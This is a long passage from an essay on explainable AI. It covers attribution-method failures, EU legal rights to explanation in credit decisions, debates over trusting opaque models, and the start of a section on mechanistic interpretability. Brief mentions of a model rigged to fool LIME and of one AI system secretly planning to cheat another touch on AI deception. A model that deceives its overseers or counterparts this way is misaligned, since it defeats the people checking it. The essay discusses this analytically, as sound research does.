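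Comparing the methods' results would have caught some of the failures described above. A regulator who ran both LIME and SHAP on a model rigged only against LIME would have seen conflicting explanations. But the methods share at least one error, which this comparison would not catch.

### Definitions of correctness

The shared error is to give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical connection with the disease being predicted. A patient's age is one example, when a model uses it only to correct a blood-pressure reading. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients among the methods that make this error. They also list counterfactual explanations, which other critics regard as well defined. The few methods that avoid the error in simple cases either don't apply to more complex models or perform poorly on them.

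Haufe and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the variable the model is meant to predict. Researchers can test explanation methods against this standard using data they construct themselves, because they know which features carry information. One such benchmark adds artificial lesions to real brain scans and checks whether the methods find them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the problem of features wrongly marked as important in the complex models that earlier remedies didn't cover.

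This standard suits someone studying the disease but not someone studying the model, which does use the patient's age. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether an explanation should describe the disease or the model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which divides one prediction among its features, from a causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed a feature. Most attribution methods can measure causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva call the use of Shapley values in XAI provably unrigorous. They would replace SHAP altogether, and they review symbolic methods, which use formal logic to work out how much each feature matters.

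A correct explanation may still fail to help anyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation has to match the model, and that this match has to improve somebody's understanding. The second step is uncertain because, in earlier experiments, some forms of explanation made people better at predicting a model's output, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions.

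### Tests that people can ignore

Since at least 2018, explainable AI has made claims that tests can show to be wrong, so in that respect it is not an empty label. Guided Backpropagation failed a test that plain gradients passed, and SHAP failed one that repeated runs of the model can pass. Later researchers disputed the first result with a better-designed experiment and built on the second with new mathematics.

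The claim is more plausible when applied to questions. Haufe and colleagues complain that attribution methods define their own problem, and this fits LIME, whose inventors never said which features it should highlight. Critics had to supply the questions: whether a map depends on the network's weights, whether an explanation reveals discrimination, and whether it predicts the effect of a change. These are reasonable questions, but a method's supporters can always reply that the method was designed to answer a different one.

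It is harder to tell whether users pay attention to the results. Létoffé and colleagues still describe SHAP as ubiquitous in 2026, but people who keep using it aren't necessarily ignoring the results. A developer might use SHAP to notice that a model relies on patients' ID numbers, then confirm it by removing them and running the model again. None of the results above counts against using SHAP this way, but a developer who skipped the confirmation would be ignoring them.

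The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that failed tests have done little to narrow the choice of methods. Its 34 respondents named 40 different methods. They mentioned feature attribution 24 times, across 16 methods. Some of this variety may reflect different purposes, but popularity guided more of these choices than rigorous research did.

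## The refused loan: explanation as a legal right

An applicant who is refused a loan can't run the lender's model or choose the method used to explain it, so she depends on what the lender tells her. European Union law sets a minimum that the lender must disclose.

### What the GDPR requires

Suppose she applies online and a program turns her down within seconds. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

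Articles 13 to 15 require the lender to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. The lender must do this whether it collects her data from her or from someone else, and she can also ask for the information.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the law's preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create an obligation by itself.

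Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the right existed. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) lists the main positions. In 2017, Goodman and Flaxman, and separately Selbst and Powles, argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic involved is a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued that year that it is not. They still wanted companies to explain their decisions, and in 2018 they proposed counterfactual explanations, which do not require describing how the model works internally.

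A second dispute was about who had made the decision. Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency. The agency could say that it only supplied a number, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling left open how much the agency has to reveal, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

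### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She complained to Austria's data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy.

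The agency lost in October 2019, when an Austrian federal court found that it had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had reached that score. The agency then provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to act because it thought the agency had already done enough.

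CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

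The information the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she couldn't afford €10 a month. The Vienna court suspected that the agency's account was false and wanted it checked, so it asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". It based this on the purpose of the provision, because nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It also compared translations of the word "meaningful", which is rendered as "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "significant" in the Spanish and Polish. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

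They set several requirements for an explanation:

- It has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the company used.
- It has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula fails this test, and so does a detailed account of every step.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it.
- If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the agency had sent CK, the agency has to explain how it arrived at the real one.

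The first requirement is about faithfulness and the second about simplicity. Afroogh and colleagues argue that no explanation of a large neural network can have both. The judges did not discuss that problem, but they suggested a type of answer that might avoid it. They said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a method that researchers proposed in response to the GDPR, and it now has the qualified approval of the court that interprets the regulation.

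The Court of Justice ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The judges also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Even if CK never sees the formula, a judge can examine it and have an expert compare it with what the agency told her.

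This remedy is slow. The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes. More than five years after CK won her first case, the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency had to give her.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about her. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

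Under Article 86, the duty to explain falls on whoever uses the system, such as the lender, rather than on the agency, as in CK's case. The right also covers decisions in which a human had a real say. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, argue that it extends to any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision. They concede that the SCHUFA ruling had already removed much of the need for the right. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't provide the same right elsewhere, so our applicant would use the GDPR against a fully automated refusal. She would need Article 86 if a loan officer had looked at the score and then made his own decision.

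It is not clear when this right begins to apply to her. Most of the AI Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 but left Article 86 unchanged.

On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too, but didn't. The amending regulation doesn't resolve this.

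A scoring system already in use when the postponed rules take effect will fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps its old system might therefore avoid the duty well beyond 2027. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

### One refusal, several true explanations

Suppose the lender uses this formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × account age + district points

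Income and debt are in thousands of euros and account age is in years. Applicants get 12 points if their address is in a district where past customers repaid well, and none otherwise. The lender grants loans to applicants who score at least 56.

Our applicant earns €30,000, owes €8,000, has had her account for two years and lives outside the favoured districts. Her score is 60 − 24 + 8 + 0 = 44, which is 12 points too low. Each of the following changes would have got her the loan:

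| What would have been different | Score |
|---|---|
| Income of €36,000 | 72 − 24 + 8 + 0 = 56 |
| Debt of €4,000 | 60 − 12 + 8 + 0 = 56 |
| Account open for five years | 60 − 24 + 20 + 0 = 56 |
| Income of €33,000 and debt of €6,000 | 66 − 18 + 8 + 0 = 56 |
| Address in a favoured district | 60 − 24 + 8 + 12 = 56 |

The lender could truthfully say "with €6,000 more income you would have got the loan", or give any of the other four answers. The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation calls for the smallest change, but that doesn't settle the matter. In euros, the change in debt is smaller than the change in income, and neither is comparable with three years of waiting. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among customers:

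distance = Σ |change in feature| ÷ typical variation of that feature

If incomes typically vary by €15,000, debts by €5,000 and account ages by six years, the distances are 0.4 for income, 0.8 for debt and 0.5 for the account. Now income is the smallest change. So the answer depends on how the lender chooses to measure distance.

The applicant may care a great deal which answer she gets. She might be able to pay off €4,000, but she can only wait for her account to age. Her lawyer would be most interested in the address, because a district can stand in for ethnicity. A lender that wants to avoid trouble would rather cite the age of the account.

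The Court of Justice partly limits this freedom. The lender has to let her understand which data it used, so it can't hide its use of her address. But the judges did not say which variation a company has to report. The lender could list her address among the data, give her the counterfactual about her account, and never mention that a different address alone would have been enough. An authority could prevent this by letting applicants choose the variation. If she asked what would have happened if she had lived across the river, the lender would only have to run the model once more.

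### When the lender gains by misleading

Ulrike von Luxburg, who with Bordt and Raidl compared explanations to statistics, thinks laws of this kind overlook the main difficulty. In a talk that Jessica Hullman described in a 2023 blog post, von Luxburg distinguished between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, the provider and the user of an explanation both want it to be accurate, as when a hospital's engineers and doctors investigate a strange diagnosis together. A refused loan is adversarial. The lender has little reason to disclose what decided the case, because applicants could then change just enough to pass.

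A lender can mislead people without lying or rigging its model. Attribution methods disagree with each other, and small changes to a model can alter a single method's output, so the lender can try several methods and publish the result that suits it. That result will be faithful by some definition. Von Luxburg concluded that trying to guarantee good explanations in adversarial settings has little value.

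The table above supports the first part of this argument, since a lender could mislead the applicant using only true statements. But the conclusion is too strong. People in legal disputes often gain by misleading each other, and courts deal with this through disclosure, experts and penalties. In CK's case, the Vienna court came to suspect that the agency's account was false because it could compare it with the refusal. Von Luxburg's argument is a good reason not to rely on an explanation that only the lender can check, but since the 2025 ruling a court can demand to see the information it is based on.

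Cooperation doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Von Luxburg presented a theorem about an extension of SHAP that gives values to groups of features as well as to single ones. The extension recovers a model exactly if it includes groups as large as the largest combination of features the model uses. Ordinary SHAP is enough for a model that only adds up single features, but anyone can read such a model without SHAP. Hullman says the methods provably work in simple cases where nobody really needs them. A network that combines many features freely needs far too many values for anyone to read.

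### Reasons, or a second model

Babic, a statistician and philosopher, and Cohen, a law professor, object to what companies provide when the law requires reasons. Their examples of such requirements include a Canadian bill that would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". They argue that people often get the output of a second, simpler model that imitates the one that made the prediction, a substitution they call a "bait and switch" in their title.

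They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", and a rule for human officials shows why lawyers might object to them. Under *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 US Supreme Court decision they cite, a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. A good reason that the agency's lawyers think of afterwards doesn't count. An imitation model's reasons also come afterwards, and they may differ from the original model's, which was Rudin's objection to ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS. The explanation might give our applicant's debt as the reason when the lender's own model had used her address.

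Babic and Cohen fault these explanations for being not unique, not sincere, and produced after the fact. As a result, the explanations often can't guide what a person does next, show why the system decided as it did, or justify blaming anyone. Babic and Cohen would rather have legislators consider requiring interpretable models and openly accept that this sometimes reduces accuracy.

The charge of insincerity fits LIME, their main example, but not a counterfactual the lender computes with its own model, because that uses no second model. The charge that explanations are not unique fits counterfactuals very well. Their complaint about guiding action also has some merit here, because if the lender retrains its model before our applicant's income reaches €36,000, it may refuse her again.

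A Court of Justice ruling has since made the switch harder to defend in Europe. Companies have to explain the procedure they "actually applied", so describing a different model that only behaves similarly would seem to fall short. Complying is easy for a lender with a short scorecard but harder for one with a large neural network, which must give each applicant an explanation that is both true and brief. The ruling therefore gives lenders a reason to prefer readable models, as Babic and Cohen want, though it does not ban black boxes.

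### What a partial reason is good for

Defenders of the legal right can reply that an applicant needs something she can contest, not the whole truth about a model. Suppose the lender tells her only that its records show a debt of €8,000, and that she would have got the loan with a debt of €4,000. She repaid most of the debt last year and now owes €3,000. With the correct figure, her score is 60 − 9 + 8 = 59, and she passes. The lender had at least five explanations to choose from and may have picked this one for its own convenience, but it still let her find the mistake. The GDPR also gives her a right to have the data corrected.

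This reply is convincing for errors of fact, which the applicant is often more likely to notice than the lender, but less convincing for discrimination. An applicant who is told only about her debt cannot discover that her address mattered, and even a full explanation of one refusal may not show how the lender treats a whole group. A regulator still has to compare decisions across groups to find that out.

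### Does the law make the research political?

The history of Article 86 gives the origin claim some support. Wendehorst and Dorffner recount that neither the European Commission's draft of the AI Act nor the member states' initial position contained a right to explanation. The European Parliament added it in 2023, and they trace it at least indirectly to an earlier opinion that Wendehorst wrote for an Austrian ministry. So politicians decided that people should have explanations. But politicians also set the limit for lead in drinking water, and that doesn't make the chemistry of measuring lead political.

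The law weakens the claim that the field is empty more than it supports it, because it gives researchers questions that don't depend on any explanation method: which data the company used, whether different data would have changed the result, and whether the applicant can understand enough to contest the decision. Anyone with access to the model can check the first two answers. The third requires studies with applicants, which XAI researchers seldom run.

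The public standard is still incomplete, because no rule specifies how closely an explanation must match the model or which counterfactual a lender must choose. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing late technical standards as one reason. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of those standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

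The law could also strengthen the shield that researchers at the French regulator describe, if authorities accept any explanation that sounds reasonable. The city of Vienna, for example, accepted "equal weighting", a short and intelligible answer. Whether legal explanations protect applicants or only reassure them will depend largely on how often authorities compare the explanations with the model.

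## The objection that machines are asked to explain more than people are

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers automated decisions. If a loan officer had refused our applicant on instinct, she would have had no such right. Some critics of XAI find this inconsistent. They argue that people trust doctors and physicists whose reasoning they can't follow, so they should be able to trust a well-tested model on the same terms.

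George Hosu makes this objection in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He calls most efforts towards explainable AI "essentially pointless", though useful as an academic pursuit and a topic for philosophers. He warns readers not to treat the essay as definitive, and he isn't asking researchers to stop. He had good reason to hope he was wrong, because part of his job involved explainable models and he had spent two years on a product that used explainability as a selling point.

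Hosu, adapting DARPA's definition, calls a system explainable if it can show people why it made a prediction, what would have changed the outcome, and how confident they can be in it. He names four obstacles to this but develops only three: complexity, tedium and differences between audiences. The fourth is that even an explanation everyone accepts seldom helps anyone improve the data or remove a bias. That claim needed more defence than the others because it has clear counterexamples. For instance, LIME exposed a text classifier's reliance on message headers, and a version trained on cleaned-up text did better on new pages.

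### Physicists and loan models

Hosu imagines asking physicists why they believe in the Higgs boson. They reduced 100 petabytes of data to a description of the particle that fits on a few pages. But to see how the data support the particle's existence, a layperson would have to learn the theory, quantum mechanics and the statistics of the experiments, which might take 6 to 20 years.

He then imagines a model that uses terabytes of data about a man called Steve, including his browsing history and videos of his visits to the bank, to recommend lending him at most $14,200. More than 314 billion of the model's internal numbers played a significant role in that figure, and Steve would need another 10 or 20 years to follow the true explanation. Hosu concludes that the model is no more unexplainable than physics. Nothing guarantees that credit risk has a simple theory, and people may have overlooked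 its complexity only because they lacked the data.

KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) had already asked why anyone should expect a short summary of a complex model, since people often build such models to express what they can't state concisely. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar thinks explanations may never catch up with growing models, but that this matters less than it seems because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. Weinberger goes furthest in *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), calling the world "the ultimate black box".

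The comparison with physics fails in one respect, because the physicists' long answer exists. Thousands of people have learned it and can teach it and argue about it. Nobody has taken the 20-year course on Steve's loan, and a list of 314 billion numbers can't serve as one. In the comments under the essay, a reader corrected Hosu's claim that the Higgs boson matters partly because it might link quantum mechanics to general relativity. The reader wrote that the particle has little to do with general relativity and helps explain why two other particles, the W and Z bosons, have mass. The reader could catch the mistake because the theory is public, whereas catching a similar mistake in an account of the loan model would require studying the model.

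Hosu also says nobody can reason about all the changes that would have altered the result. That is true, but Steve probably cares about only two or three, and a counterfactual explanation could cover those.

A later essay, *a parable of explainability*, reuses the passage on physics and credit but draws a less certain lesson from it. The essay finds no clear-cut answer to whether people should accept complex models in place of theories they can explain. It argues that clever theories are appealing but almost never predict much without additional models for each specific problem.

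### Answers that nobody wants to learn

Other problems are simple enough for people to understand, but Hosu thinks nobody should have to understand them. His examples include pricing a new brand of luxury sparkling water and working out which bacterium caused a blotch on a dental scan. People might want to study the laws of nature for 20 years, but few would want to spend even a few weeks on sparkling-water supply chains.

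He illustrates this with an imagined conversation about a blocked card payment. The system reports that the payment looks fraudulent because it is a $340 withdrawal on a Monday, which accounts for 60–80% of its confidence. The payment would have passed on a Tuesday, or at $320, or under any of 120,123 other combinations of conditions. Understanding why $340 differs from $320 would take two weeks of studying card transactions.

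One reader objected that every example has interesting generalisations. Understanding blotches on scans could help prevent gum disease, for instance, and understanding fraud shows how cheats adapt. This is true, but it doesn't answer Hosu's point about effort, because most people still won't do the studying. The conversation is a better reply, because by the second answer the cardholder knows which payment caused the trouble and can confirm that she made it. The two weeks of study are for someone at the bank, who might gladly do it if the rule about Mondays was blocking thousands of honest customers.

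### Explanations that convince some people

Hosu's argument about audiences starts with a joke in which an algorithm that runs psychology surveys finds that people who like Japanese culture tend to be introverts. The algorithm defends the finding with 311 participants, a p-value and a chain of citations. A psychology professor is satisfied, a machine-learning researcher attacks the statistics, and a Reddit user accepts the result because it suits his politics.

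Hosu's serious example is vaccines. An AI system could defend a vaccine with a thousand pages on statistics, biology and the philosophy of science. It could also make a fake video in which a sceptic's dead mother and local priest recommend the injection. Hosu thinks most people who accept vaccines do so because of something more like the video, even though the thousand pages seem the better explanation. He is passionate about medicine himself, but has read only two papers on vaccine trials. A reader replied that trust in science need not be blind, because people can check a few claims for themselves and trust sources whose claims keep holding up. Users could treat a model the same way.

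The example shows that persuading people and informing them are different goals, and it is a fair criticism of any XAI research that measures success by user satisfaction. It is a much weaker criticism of DARPA's test of whether users could predict what a system would do next, because a person can dislike an explanation and still pass that test.

### Two clusters of protein

Hosu then asks what should happen when people reject a true explanation. Suppose two clusters of protein help a model find cancerous cells in microscope images. Cluster A has an AUC of 0.99 and cluster B has 0.989, so A would wrongly rank about 10 of every 1,000 pairs of cancerous and healthy cells, and B about 11. The two clusters almost always appear together when the model correctly detects cancer. But B looks dark and ugly, while A looks harmless even to the best oncologist.

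Suppose an explanation method reports that A contributed 51% to a decision and B 49%. A doctor marks this as wrong because B looks much more like cancer. The engineers could give B more weight, but the model would then miss slightly more cancers or flag slightly more healthy cells. Hosu thinks making that change would be irrational. He asks why, if people wouldn't give up a tiny, known amount of accuracy for an explanation they find reasonable, they should give up an unknown amount to make models explainable in general. Time and computing power spent on explanations also can't go into improving predictions.

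The best reply in the comments was that this model is already explained. Anyone can see which features it uses, how much weight each has, and that A is a slightly better sign. The doctor understands the explanation but dislikes it. The example is a good argument against letting taste override evidence, but it doesn't show that explanations lack value, since the doctor and the engineers needed one to have their disagreement.

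The example also rules out the main reason to listen to the doctor, which is that the model's advantage in tests may not hold elsewhere. Hosu stipulates careful testing, with no patient's samples in both the training and test data, and the reader who defended the model assumed that the small gap was real. In a hospital, cluster A might be a side effect of how one laboratory stains its slides. The model would still score better by using it in tests on more slides from that laboratory. If a doctor says that A looks like nothing at all, the engineers have a reason to try slides from elsewhere, which they can do before changing any weights. Another reader suggested that explanations may help prevent a model from fitting the quirks of its test data, and Hosu agreed that they often might.

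### What access to every parameter leaves unanswered

In another exchange in the comments, a reader imagined two advanced AI systems negotiating a deal, each able to inspect the other's internal numbers, and asked whether one could find out if the other planned to cheat. Hosu replied that anyone with access to everything about an algorithm is guaranteed to be able to know anything they want about it.

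With enough computing power, an observer can run a copy of a system to see what it does in one exact situation. But observers usually want to know about a whole class of future situations, which may be impossible to list or even define. The behaviour they want to predict, such as cheating, may also lack a precise definition or depend on consequences too distant to simulate. And if two systems each base their behaviour on what the other will do, neither may be able to finish simulating the other.

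Hosu answered that he had meant only particular outputs, which anyone can get by running the algorithm. The distinction between particular outputs and general facts applies to ordinary models too. A bank can calculate its model's score for any applicant, but it can't establish this way that the model never penalises people for something irrelevant. For that it needs a general fact about the model, and one purpose of explanation research is to find such facts.

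### LeCun's case for testing

Yann LeCun took Hosu's side of the question in a 2017 debate at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists the debate as part of a symposium on interpretable machine learning. The organisers were not neutral, having written in the symposium's description, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that plain black boxes would not be enough for safe self-driving cars because engineers have to understand rare but serious mistakes.

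According to people who followed the debate, LeCun argued that testing is what ultimately counts. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and drugs win approval through trials. Caruana replied that some faults in the tests become visible only when people can read the model, and cited the pneumonia case. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful. He made a similar argument in another dispute at the same conference, after a speaker compared machine learning to alchemy. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

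The aspirin comparison is sound, but it calls for stronger evidence than a good test score. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients and not others, watch for harm, and stop if too many people die. Scoring a model on old hospital records involves none of this, because no doctor has yet acted on its advice. A proper trial would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending some asthmatics home, so reading the rule was cheaper and safer.

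The most direct reply to LeCun's position came days later, in Bau's *In Code We Trust?* (2017). Bau grants that engineers test image and speech systems more heavily than anyone tests a new employee, and that many of his physician friends regard a rigorous trial as the ultimate proof. But he objects that no test can be exhaustive. A system with just 1,000 bits of input has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The world also changes, partly because adversaries try to beat any new system as soon as it appears.

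The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a random sample can be informative about an enormous population. If a model's true error rate were one in 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 random cases without a mistake, however many inputs are possible. But this calculation holds only if future cases resemble the sample, so Bau's second objection is the serious one. He thinks people have always dealt with unforeseen situations by writing down general rules, as in law, engineering and science, and that computer code should likewise follow rules people can understand.

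### Pursuing the real aims directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan would ask what people want explanations for, instead of debating explanations themselves. Pedeferri (2021) summarises her case in *Against Interpretability*. Definitions of interpretability require that a person can understand a system, but they don't specify what understanding is or whether the person must understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. An account of the inner workings may also be the wrong kind of answer. If you ask someone why they gave an answer, you don't want to hear which of their neurons fired. Interpretability is also only a means to ends such as fairness, and there may be other ways to reach them.

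The complaint about definitions is less damaging than it sounds. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, notes that philosophers have never agreed on a general account of explanation either, but people can still say what they want in a specific case. CK didn't need a theory of explanation to ask how a credit agency had judged her unable to afford €10 a month.

Krishnan's important point is about means and ends, and it works better for some ends than for others. If the aim is accuracy on cases like those in the test data, measuring it is enough. Fairness is harder to establish this way. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) partly supports her, since being able to read how a model uses harmless-looking variables isn't enough to certify it as fair. Somebody still has to decide which groups to compare and then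 compare their outcomes. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that a person's idea of fairness may be too abstract to build fully into a system. An explanation that mentioned the applicant's address might lead a regulator to compare districts when they hadn't thought to.

Safety is the hardest goal to check directly, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim still exempt some systems from needing explanations, including software that sorts mail by postal code and even systems that prevent aircraft from colliding. They distinguish uncertainty, which engineers can measure and allow for, from incompleteness, where the problem as stated leaves out something important. For example, a medical system might choose the best drug for lowering cholesterol without considering whether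 patients will keep taking it, and tests of how well the drug lowers cholesterol on paper would not reveal the omission.

A black box is also less worrying when someone can check each answer. Even Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can verify or correct the output. A bank can't verify a refusal this way, because it never finds out whether the person it turned away would have repaid.

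### What people offer besides reasons

The objection is that asking more of models is a double standard, since human experts can't fully explain themselves either and may invent their reasons after the fact. But people don't trust experts only because of the reasons they give. People can also question experts, train them, check their judgments against those of rivals and hold them liable. A tested but unexplained model can offer some of the same grounds for trust.

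A model is easier to test than a person in one respect. A lender can run the same application 10,000 times with small changes, and neither fatigue nor memory of earlier answers will affect the results. Nobody can find out what a loan officer would have decided if the applicant had had a different accent. But a loan officer who gives a reason, unlike a model that produces only a score, commits herself to something a colleague can check. If she says that €8,000 of debt is too much on a €30,000 income, the colleague can look for a similar customer whom she approved.

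Doctors and models are more comparable in their training, since engineers can give a model more tests than any medical student will ever take. But a model is harder to correct afterwards. A radiologist who learns that she has been paying attention to a hospital's watermark can ignore it and keep the rest of her skill. Engineers can retrain a model, but they first have to discover that the watermark was the problem, and then they have to test everything again.

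Rivals can check a model's predictions if its owner lets them, so the usual obstacle is secrecy rather than complexity. Before they can check its reasoning, somebody has to work out what that reasoning is. A model also repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. A bank's loan officers have different blind spots, so an applicant refused at one branch may do better at another. If every branch uses the same model, they will all make the same mistake about her.

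Liability is the one safeguard that a model can't provide at all, because a model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. A person or company therefore has to answer for it. Philosophers of science have recently disagreed about whether anyone can properly answer for a system that nobody fully understands.

### Koskinen and Peters on answering for an opaque system

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the widely held view that modern science depends on trust between people. No member of a large research team can check everything, so each has to count on the others' honesty and care. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, since a colleague who invents data betrays you in a way that a broken thermometer does not. Scientists can still use instruments they don't understand, because someone else understands them and can answer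 for them.

Koskinen argues that with many AI systems, nobody can take informed responsibility for the choices the system makes. She uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys' idea of essential opacity, which applies when human limits prevent anyone from knowing everything relevant about how a process reaches its results. A system that classifies images for a study may make choices that involve values, such as which kind of error to risk. It can also fail in bizarre ways. Researchers designed a small colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture, and the reason it worked is not entirely clear.

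Much like LeCun, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen thinks their account describes current practice well but leaves out who is accountable.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers by comparing AI systems with people. In his example, a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan and justifies the diagnosis by citing amyloid plaques in a particular region, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accuracy. She can't report everything that went on in her mind, and something irrelevant may have influenced her. Peters argues that if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist. He thinks an AI system can in principle offer the same three kinds of support, with an XAI method to highlight what mattered in the scan.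 He adds that Koskinen's view would let developers escape responsibility by pleading opacity. Koskinen denies this in a reply he quotes, saying that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools they can't answer for in an informed way.

Peters is right that complete transparency is too much to ask, but Koskinen had already acknowledged in her original article that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves. She gives this as one reason why they document their work for others to check.

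The radiologist also explains more by pointing to plaques than Peters allows. Her training and record have obvious counterparts for a model. But when she points to plaques, a colleague can look at the same scan, and both know from medical research how plaques relate to the disease. If a saliency map highlights tissue with no known significance, the colleague learns which area the model was sensitive to but still can't judge whether the diagnosis makes sense.

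The wider dispute continues. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Baron's claim that a good track record can justify trust in unexplainable AI, against Fan, who thinks opacity rules this out. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a more practical view. He considers opacity a problem in medicine to the extent that it prevents people from ensuring that a model works in new settings or interferes with doctors' decisions.

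Peters's defence of opaque AI gives little support to the view that XAI is pointless, because it depends on XAI research succeeding. He sets five conditions for trusting the developers of an opaque system. The first four concern accuracy, expert validation, collaboration with scientists and continued monitoring. The fifth is that explanations of the system's outputs must be understandable, plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful to what the system does. He admits that current methods may have a long way to go before they meet the last condition.

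## Mechanistic interpretability: a new field or a new name

Peters wants explanations that are faithful to what a model does, but LIME and SHAP work from outside the model and can't show how it gets from inputs to outputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code that people can read. People also use the name for the community that does this work, and some critics think this has become its main meaning.

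### How a model completes "ABABA"

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, h, for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a component called an MLP transforms each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list:

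h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Suppose a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this kind of prediction to two attention heads in different layers:

1. The earlier head copies to each token the identity of the token before it. Both Bs now carry the information "preceded by A".
2. The later one, the induction head, compares the current token (the final A) with this information. It gives most weight to tokens that follow an A, which are the two Bs.
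3. The induction head copies the content of those tokens forward, which makes B more likely as the next token.

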